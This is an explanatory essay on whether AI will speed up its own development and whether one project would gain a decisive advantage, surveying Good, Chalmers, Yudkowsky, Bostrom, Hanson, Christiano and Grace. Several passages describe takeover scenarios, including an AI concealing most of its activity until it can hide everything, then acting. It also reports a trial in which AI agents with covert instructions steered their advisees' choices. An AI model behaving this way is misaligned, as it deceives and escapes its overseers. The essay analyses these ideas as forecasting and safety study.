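# Will AI speed up its own creation, and who would build the first advanced system?

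## What it means for AI to help build AI

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The term applies whether people do most of the work or none of it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it in the same broad way in his 2026 paper, which works out the mathematics of the process. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is under way at the leading AI companies. Nobody yet knows whether it will make AI progress much faster, or whether a speed-up would put one builder far ahead. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about both questions in the early 1960s, when the most impressive programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems.

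### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

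In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning behind "unquestionably". Suppose that people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design something better than the best machine people could design, and so something better than itself. The same holds for each successor. If every machine uses this ability, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers allowed that disasters, disinclination or active prevention might stop them from using it.

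Even without such an obstacle, a series of AI systems, each more intelligent than the last, may improve only a little in total. The argument therefore also needs what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy describes this as the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Some self-improving software does not meet this condition. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it rewrites its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

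Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the designers only get faster. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and each doubling also doubles the designers' own speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but the arithmetic shows how much depends on the shrinking intervals. Ord proves that if each cycle of improvement instead takes a fixed time, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite by any finite date.

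In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a baby, then a "baby Newton". People would educate the "baby Newton", teach it about its own construction and ask it for a better design. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in a science, which does not require infinite growth. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it had none. Current usage is close to his. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

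Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument requires only that it surpass them at designing machines. So it matters what designing such a machine involves.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, reading the results, choosing what to try next). In practice, the two alternate throughout.

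Building AI starts with coming up with ideas, such as changing the network's architecture or removing a kind of data that seems to do harm, and choosing the few worth testing. AI systems can suggest ideas and rank them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases beating human experts. But choosing between two ideas that someone else has written down is easier than finding a good one. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated how much autonomy AI could take on in their own work. Their ratings put experimentation and deployment at the fourth of five levels, and the design of architectures and learning algorithms at the second.

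The next step is to turn the idea into code. AI has taken over more of this step than any other, and now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Engineers set a goal and increasingly let AI choose the method.

The next step is to run small experiments. A full-sized model costs too much to use for routine testing, so researchers train small models, compare them and extrapolate to larger ones. An AI agent, meaning a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text, can run much of this cycle alone. Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this work. It gives the model code that trains a small model, and the new model must repeatedly rewrite, run and time the code to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Agents save researchers time, but they still use compute, the hardware companies need to train models, run experiments and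 operate finished systems.

The model also needs data. Companies collect text and expert demonstrations, throw out the bad material, and generate a growing share of the data artificially. AI systems already filter training data and grade answers on a massive scale, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop with staff from frontier companies. One participant described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made by himself. These are simulated tasks on which a future model could train by trial and error.

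A large training run commits a great deal of compute to a single model and can last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Engineers spread the run over many machines, watch for signs of failure and intervene as it proceeds, often by rule of thumb. AI could do the monitoring and repairs, though Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on how well it does them. More diligent monitoring, whether by people or AI, does not make the run finish sooner. That requires a more efficient training method or more chips. After the main run, further training on particular skills can improve the same model repeatedly.

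Staff then test the model to learn what it can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous. AI systems can write the tests, mark them and summarise the results. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also makes staff depend on AI testers, and a flawed tester might pass a flawed successor. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model. The model can start helping to build its successor before that decision, because companies often use a new model in their own research before the public sees it.

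Toner and colleagues arrange these tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then ideas, then strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before AI can do the whole job.

### A fast loop and a slow one

AI can speed up its own development in two ways. The first is through better software, which includes better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising the work. Many of these gains raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. For example, if a new method halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many as soon as someone installs the new version.

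The hardware route is much slower. AI can help design a chip, but a factory still has to make it, and someone has to build a data centre with a power supply to house it. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that these cycles take years, so they concentrate on the software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this is possible depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists summarise in a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*.

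The speed of the loop depends on how long each step takes. Ord compares it to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for the ear to notice. In AI development, a step might take months, or even years if it includes new hardware. Better tools and extra training on an existing model shorten the wait, but a new model built from scratch still has to go through its training run.

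Neither route requires a machine that matches people at everything, since a system could do all of AI research and still be useless at nursing. AI research is done almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. The companies that want to automate it have unmatched data on how it is done and a strong commercial reason to try. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that AI may well automate this work before most other kinds. Some people at Toner's workshop thought it obvious that a system that could do AI research would be good at nearly everything else too, while others expected a long and costly effort to gather data for each new field.

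The loop can begin to matter before AI does all of the research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a person who only chooses directions while AI does the rest can steer far more work than before. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Epoch AI, 2026) lists more than sixty research tasks, scores how far AI automates each, and notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation. It could also fail to start, because the tasks left to people may delay all the others, or because the loop may speed research up by only a fixed multiple.

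### Which system counts as the first advanced one

In this report, "the first advanced system" means the first AI system that can do all the work of AI research. "Full automation" is the point when that system arrives and no task in the field needs human labour. "The run-up" is the period before that, when people still make most of the decisions.

Other markers would give other dates. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sets a low marker at AI that speeds up the labour in AI research threefold. It sets a much higher one at AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task they could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing at most five times as much. Good's ultraintelligent machine would come later still. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, has a test close to the definition used here, which is whether a system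 told to make a better version of itself can do so on its own. He told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that such a system is more likely than not by the end of 2028.

The date of full automation also depends on what counts as "AI research". Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of hardware, so by their definition full automation requires machines that can run a chip factory. Any claim that a company is "ahead" depends on such definitions, because the first company to triple its research labour may not be the first to do without human researchers.

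AI may also be able to do research without being allowed to do it alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) counts the transfer of research to AI as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no person involved. A company might own the first advanced system for some time while deliberately keeping people in charge of it.

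### Who builds it

The builder of such a system could mean the company, government or joint project that controls the chips, sets the goals and decides what to release. It could also mean whoever does the work, which may be a large number of AI agents. Good wrote about both. In 1962 he supposed that the first two machines might come from America and Russia, hoped that they would agree to join into one, and thought it desirable that a single machine should eventually be under United Nations control. In 1965 he wrote about who would do the work, saying that after the first ultraintelligent machine, machines would design all the rest.

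For now, people still have real control over AI research. Pistillo and colleagues judge that AI agents are close to taking over the execution of research and are fast taking over its review, while people set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. People could lose that control without any change of ownership, because managers who cannot follow the research may simply approve what the agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. One trial is little evidence of how the chief scientist of an AI company would behave, but it does show that a person's approval is weak proof that the person made the decision. Automation could also leave control with fewer people before it removes human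 control altogether. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that with far fewer human researchers, a handful of people might decide what to develop and deploy. Questions about a single leading project concern the organisation in charge, unless they are expressly about the workers.

Three questions need separate answers. Does AI progress accelerate as AI takes on more of the research, or do the gains shrink with each round? If it accelerates, does that favour one project, or do rivals speed up together? And how much will people's choices about chips, secrecy, alliances and oversight settle before any system can do the research alone?

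## The case that one project will pull far ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, expects an intelligence explosion to happen inside a single AI project and put that project far ahead of the rest of the world. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reached a similar but more hedged conclusion a year after Yudkowsky set out his reasons at length. Both claim that AI will improve very quickly once it does most of the improving. They also claim that the gains will stay with whoever reaches that point first, which someone could reject while accepting the first claim.

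### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split more atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

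The first nuclear pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on how soon each return arrives as well as on how large it is.

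Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so reinvesting the gains soon adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and many AI systems gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. An AI rewrites its own software or rents more computers, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory.

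Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. This would require an AI to make large gains by doing better computer science than its makers did, on computers it already has or can quickly get. It would have to keep reinvesting those gains until it was far better than people at solving problems, and then turn that ability into physical power. In his example of that last step, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machines. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system from the AI company DeepMind, has since become good enough at predicting protein structures to replace some laboratory work, but it has not led to anything like those machines. Yudkowsky had a far more general system in mind, but AlphaFold 2 shows that solving one famous problem may not make the next one solvable.

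### Evidence from brains and computers

Nobody has seen an AI improve itself in this way. The nearest precedent Yudkowsky can find is the growth of human intelligence under natural selection, which works by trial and error without foresight. If intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But by his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only 1.8 million. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the growth in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

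He also argues from the energy used by the human brain, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it required.

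Yudkowsky raises several difficulties himself. The named fossils are arbitrary markers. Selection on brains may also have become much stronger in our lineage, in which case the later steps took more evolutionary effort than the dates suggest. He replies that under steeply diminishing returns, other species should have nearly caught up with us, the way many species have evolved poisons. A harder problem is that people reached the moon partly because there are many of us and we can talk. If language was a one-time gain, we shouldn't expect an AI to repeat it. He answers that people may be only just past that threshold, since they pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and schooling, while an AI could copy a complete skill. All this is fair evidence against the fizzle, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how fast an AI would improve.

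Yudkowsky "folds in" the curve of steady progress to account for an AI that designs its own successor. Natural selection improved brains from outside with roughly constant pressure, whereas each success makes the AI better at producing the next, so its progress accelerates. He expects a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with steady progress only in a narrow range between the two.

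Yudkowsky also makes a simpler case from the history of computing. It applies Chalmers's speed explosion to Moore's law, which in one common version has computing power doubling every 18 months. He treats this mainly as an illustration, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. His example is chess, which the program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Garry Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of Yudkowsky's crude estimate for a human brain. The brain didn't evolve to play chess or do science, so he expects similar room for improvement in science. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a research programme, so a gap of that size may not carry over.

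### One project against the world

Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what humanity effectively applies to AI research. The brains of all seven billion people together perform around 10^26 operations a second, but he thinks this figure hugely overstates what an AI would have to compete with. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists do not work on AI. Those who do must sleep, spend years in school, and explain their ideas to one another in words, and much of their work duplicates someone else's.

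Yudkowsky's most direct reason for thinking that one project could outpace everyone is mostly a judgement that adding more people does little to speed up science. One of his supporting examples is a chess match that Kasparov won against "The World", a large group of opponents who conferred online. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading their forum during the game, and admitted that this weakens the example substantially.

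The leader must also stay ahead. An obvious objection is that knowledge builds on knowledge, yet the most advanced country has not left all the others behind. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3 per cent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, human genetic improvements never reached chimpanzees, so they fell further and further behind.

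To pull far ahead, an AI project would have to keep its rivals from using its improvements, just as chimpanzees couldn't use those of humans. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why this might happen. AI designs could differ so much that one system's improvements are useless to another. There might be few serious projects, and they might keep their methods secret, as hedge funds do. An AI would also have less reason to sell a discovery than a novelist has to sell a book, because it can immediately apply a better learning algorithm to itself, while a novelist gains little from being the only reader.

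He argues that a leading project's strongest protection is speed. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival would have to find the same trick within those five seconds. He does not think anything that extreme is plausible, but over longer periods too, faster gains leave rivals less time to copy them.

Speed is also central to Yudkowsky's argument in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects their online exchange from 2008. The economist Robin Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, including unequal resources, leaks of information and shared standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson, who expects many builders to advance together, doubted that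 AI would have more of this advantage than people with good tools.

Yudkowsky has moved a little towards Hanson on copying. In 2013 he accepted that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared code, and that AI designs might become more alike. Designs have since become more alike, and most leading language models now use the same basic kind of network, the transformer. This makes it easier for a rival to use a stolen or published idea, but the rival still has to find out what the idea is, so Yudkowsky's argument now depends more on secrecy.

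### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the question of speed into one equation:

*dI/dt = O / R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *dI/dt* is how fast it rises. *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Progress can speed up because more effort goes in, improvement gets easier, or both.

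Bostrom thinks an AI system might become easier to improve around human level. A single missing insight might have held the system back. The system might suddenly be able to read and understand everything people have written. There might also be plenty of spare hardware to run more copies, which he calls a "hardware overhang". He also expects effort to rise, at first because a promising project attracts staff and money.

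Later, most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. Bostrom divides this effort, which he calls optimisation power, into contributions from the system, the rest of its project, and the outside world. The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. After that, anything that makes the system more capable also adds substantially to the effort going into the next improvement.

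He works through an example. Before the crossover, people supply a constant amount of effort, *c*. Each gain makes the next one proportionately easier, so that *R* = 1/*I*, and capability doubles every 18 months. Now let the system contribute effort equal to its own capability. At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so the total effort is twice what it was, and from then on

*dI/dt = (c + I) × I*

Solving this equation gives the following times.

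| Capability compared with the crossover | Months since the crossover | Months for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 times | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 | under 0.1 |

The equation gives an infinite value at 18 months, but Bostrom says its assumptions would fail before then, as the system neared the physical limits of computing. He meant the equations "for illustration only". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes that phrase to defend him against a critic who objected to treating intelligence as a single number.

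The result depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. If it stays constant and the system does all the work, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and capability grows linearly. A system can therefore pass the crossover without an explosion. Bostrom accepts that nobody knows how recalcitrance changes in the range that matters, and he allows for a slow transition.

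### From a fast transition to a decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The holder could then create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. That body could be a world democracy as well as a tyranny or a machine.

Whether a leader gets that far depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, compared with the gap between projects. To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union developed. The second country followed the first by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for putting a person in space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently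 aimed warheads. If the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish it before any other project began, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

A transition lasting months or years may or may not leave one project far ahead, and Bostrom gives an example in which it does. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point where the system supplies most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, the rival is still three months short of the crossover, even though the two transitions overlapped for six months.

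The leader must also keep its methods from leaking. In the nuclear and space races, the second country often had spies, published research, or at least the knowledge that it could be done. Bostrom thinks a leading AI project might avoid being copied this way. A rival that falls too far behind may not understand the new methods well enough to copy them, and a sufficiently advanced leader could sabotage the competition. Once AI does the work, the project would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or poach. Until then, however, the people who know how the system works can change jobs.

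The leader also has to be willing to use its lead. The United States had the only atomic bombs for about four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Readers argued over this case in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. One thought that an immediate attack could have given America control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would have survived losing a few cities. A third suggested that a government would refuse a 50-50 gamble between supremacy and ruin, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. If the second reader is right, the case is weak evidence about restraint, because the American advantage was never decisive.

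People also disagree about how large an advantage a project would need. One estimate in the same discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to compete with the rest of the world. Someone objected that a project would not have to match the whole economy if it could defeat the main armies. Others cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, though smallpox and many local allies also helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answered that an AI could find local allies too.

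### Which premises are about one project

Many of the premises so far are about AI in general. If better algorithms are easy for an AI to find, or recalcitrance falls at human level, that should be true for every project with a similar system. These premises support a fast transition, but they do not show that one project will pull far ahead. That requires the leader to supply most of its own improvement, keep the results to itself, and finish before its rivals can respond.

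Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, set out Bostrom's argument for a fast transition in ten steps and concluded that it does not hold. She thought the weakest step was the claim that rapid progress at human level would either be explosive in itself or soon lead to the crossover. An ordinary organisation such as Google is far from that point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A project gets a strong feedback loop only if it makes something that does most of the project's work.

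The crossover, the point at which an AI drives most of its own improvement, is easier to imagine now than it was in 2014, because an AI that does AI research is much closer to it than a search engine is. But a company that sells access to its model also speeds up its rivals' research, so only the progress that comes from its unreleased models and methods belongs to it alone. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate.

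The discussion under *Superintelligence 6* also contains a good objection to Bostrom's overhangs. An AI that reads extremely fast would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and a project that could gain from more computers would probably have bought them already. Language models have confirmed the point about reading, because they learn from vast amounts of text long before they match human experts. So at least one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden fall in recalcitrance looks weaker today.

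In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo responds to the objection that one project cannot out-innovate everyone else combined. He grants that rivals would be having their own intelligence explosions, and that several leading nations always kept each other in check during the Industrial Revolution. He still thinks a gradual transition could end with one power in control. If he is right, the case for a single winner does not depend entirely on the transition being as fast as Yudkowsky expects, but with a slower one it needs some other reason why followers fail to catch up. The model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* includes two possible reasons: data from wide deployment that improves the product, and profits that pay for more chips.

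The leader must also make its position last. RAND, an American policy research institute, contrasts the view that rivals will eventually catch up through imitation and investment with the view that a leader in AI could entrench itself permanently. Bostrom argues that the leader would disable its competitors while it could. Whether the advantage is permanent therefore depends partly on what the leader chooses to do, which can't be predicted from growth curves.

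### Yudkowsky's objections to gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the transition will be short. He agrees that very fast and surprising progress could give one project a decisive advantage, but he expects more gradual progress. He forecasts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky replied to him at length in 2021.

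Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse system will come first but denies that its effects will be only slightly smaller. He notes that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but did not get a tenth of the way to the moon, and that no cryptocurrency with nearly all the ideas behind Bitcoin did a tenth of its business a year earlier. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point, which is that a small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities at once, whatever the process optimizes for.

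Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He agrees with Christiano that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, but he thinks it might come only a month or even an hour earlier. A nuclear pile with a *k* of 0.999 is almost identical to one with a *k* of 1.001, but only the second has a runaway chain reaction.

He also doubts that the economy would give any warning. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months, and an AI that can build houses still needs planning permission. He expects output to stay near its usual trend until some system is capable enough to get around such obstacles. He adds that a system able to hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change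 in behaviour.

These are good reasons not to assume that steady technical progress has steady effects. They do not show that AI research has a threshold of this kind, or that only one project would be near it when it was reached. Some of what has happened since favours Christiano. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before anything more dramatic happened, and this is roughly how it went. He also expected enormous investment in AI and chips to come first, perhaps trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said was "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. The boom in data-centre construction counts against Yudkowsky on this point.

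Yudkowsky could reply that a nuclear pile also behaves predictably until *k* passes 1. But the physicists in Chicago could calculate how many layers of uranium they needed to reach that point. When Christiano asked whether they could at least agree on a way to measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky did not see what anyone would put on the vertical axis of the graph.

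## The case that many builders will advance together

AI could speed up its own creation enormously without putting any single project far ahead. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, holds roughly this view. He extrapolated from earlier accelerations such as farming and industry, and according to Yudkowsky, he estimated that the next one would double the world economy every month. But he doubts that one small team could keep such growth to itself.

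### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", the opening post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, starts from ordinary toolmaking. One tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form loops, as when a lathe cuts the parts for a better lathe. When the loops are short and the links are strong, a set of tools may improve very quickly. Hanson calls this a storm of mutual improvement and says most storms soon end. By his count, no more than three in history were big and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

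Hanson then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan. A company called UberTool has found a promising set of tools and wants millions to push them through such a storm. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. With a prize that large, even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. He asks what could persuade an investor that UberTool has even that chance.

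UberTool is a hypothetical firm that improves its own tools, much as Yudkowsky's AI project would improve its own code. Hanson thinks the plan would fail because good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate as a large community builds and uses tools. A secretive firm has only its own staff to find them, while everyone else's tools keep getting better.

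Trade and copying spread the gains further. When firms need inputs from one another, some of the winner's profit goes to its suppliers. Rivals copy what leaks out, and shared standards make that easier. With more competitors, the best also usually leads the second best by less. In Hanson's account of history, one early form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily.

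In "Dreams of Autarky", an essay from 1999 that he reused in the debate, Hanson argued that futurists overestimate how self-sufficient a future group could be. A small group could take over only if progress in its field depended solely on advances it could keep producing itself, and if those advances were enough to beat everyone else. He accepted that isolated groups are becoming more capable, but connected groups are too, and they remain far ahead of isolated ones. Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer does its own hard calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised machines. Developments in AI have since favoured Hanson's view on this point, because most people who use a leading model use specialised chips in someone else's data centre.

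### Engelbart's team

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people build better tools, and led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that later became the basis of the web.

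Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century in considerable detail long before most people did, and he deliberately used it to improve itself. Hanson reasoned that if UberTool's plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for Engelbart. But Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at making tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because Engelbart would still have lacked the thousands of small improvements behind it.

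Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gives a different reason. Engelbart's team produced very little of the progress it relied on. Others made its chips and generated its electricity. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half of 1 per cent. The mouse did spread across the world, as Yudkowsky points out, but slowly, and the whole economy shared the benefit.

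Under either explanation, the outcome depends on how much of the progress a project uses comes from its own work. If an AI company produced half of the progress it used, the same 50 per cent gain would speed it up by 25 per cent. Engelbart's project is therefore good evidence about a team of people with better software, but weaker evidence about a company whose software does the research. He also ran out of money, so nobody knows what his tools would have made possible in another ten years.

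### Why overtaking the world takes a large jump

Katja Grace, who also criticised Bostrom's argument for a fast transition, has a more general reason to doubt that one group will overtake everyone. A group can get ahead in one big jump, or by growing slightly faster than the rest of the world for a long time. Growing faster for that long can't be luck, so the group must have an advantage that no rival comes close to matching, and gaining that advantage is itself a big jump. Both routes therefore need a big jump, and Grace says no human invention has yet provided one that was big enough.

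Yudkowsky treats the fact that humans overtook other species as a precedent. Grace argues that the conditions were unusual, because species cannot learn from one another the way people constantly do.

Secrecy also makes many inventions less useful. In Grace's example, an inventor who kept writing secret would have had only his own notes to read, though someone who foresaw writing might have expected him to record all the world's knowledge and use it to take over. Software also improves through use, so a group that hides its innovations will probably grow more slowly than the rest of the economy combined.

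Grace thinks people misjudge human-level AI in particular. Building it tomorrow would be a huge jump, which is a reason to think nobody will. If it comes in small steps, several groups will probably be close to it, and earlier systems that can improve themselves a little will already have sped up the whole field. She makes an exception for an AI that could match the output of the rest of the world within days, since it could stop its rivals however close they were. She had seen no good evidence that this was likely.

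A weakness in her argument from history is that people had to improve every earlier invention themselves. The closer an AI comes to doing its own research, the less we can learn about it from those inventions.

Hanson gives more specific reasons to doubt a big jump, and *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints fifteen of them. One is that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance. Another is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. The point about architecture now looks doubtful, because the transformer made a large difference to language models. But Google researchers published the design in 2017 and rivals soon built on it, which is how Hanson expects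 good ideas to spread.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, observed that three things are rare: very sudden advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret inside one project for long. One project would need all three to take over. If they were independent, the combination would be extremely unlikely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two probably go together, since a system that could improve itself would also improve quickly. That leaves secrecy as the requirement most likely to fail.

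### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on how firms trade. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. He expects a slightly worse AI system to bring almost the same rate of growth and almost the same military capabilities as the most powerful one.

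An early version that earns money also attracts competitors. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has written about self-improving AI since the 2000s, compared this to early aviation in a comment on Muehlhauser's page. Almost no money went into aeroplanes before 1910. Once the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris convinced people that flying machines worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Aviation had a feedback loop too, but it ran through a whole industry, as better aeroplanes attracted investment that paid for further improvements.

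Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", although he points out that it would have AI change the world sooner than a fast takeoff would. He made the view precise by forecasting that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. He also expects it to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise any one-year doubling would also count as a four-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the 3 per cent that Christiano uses as his starting point. Even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

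History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, so both exceptions are uncertain.

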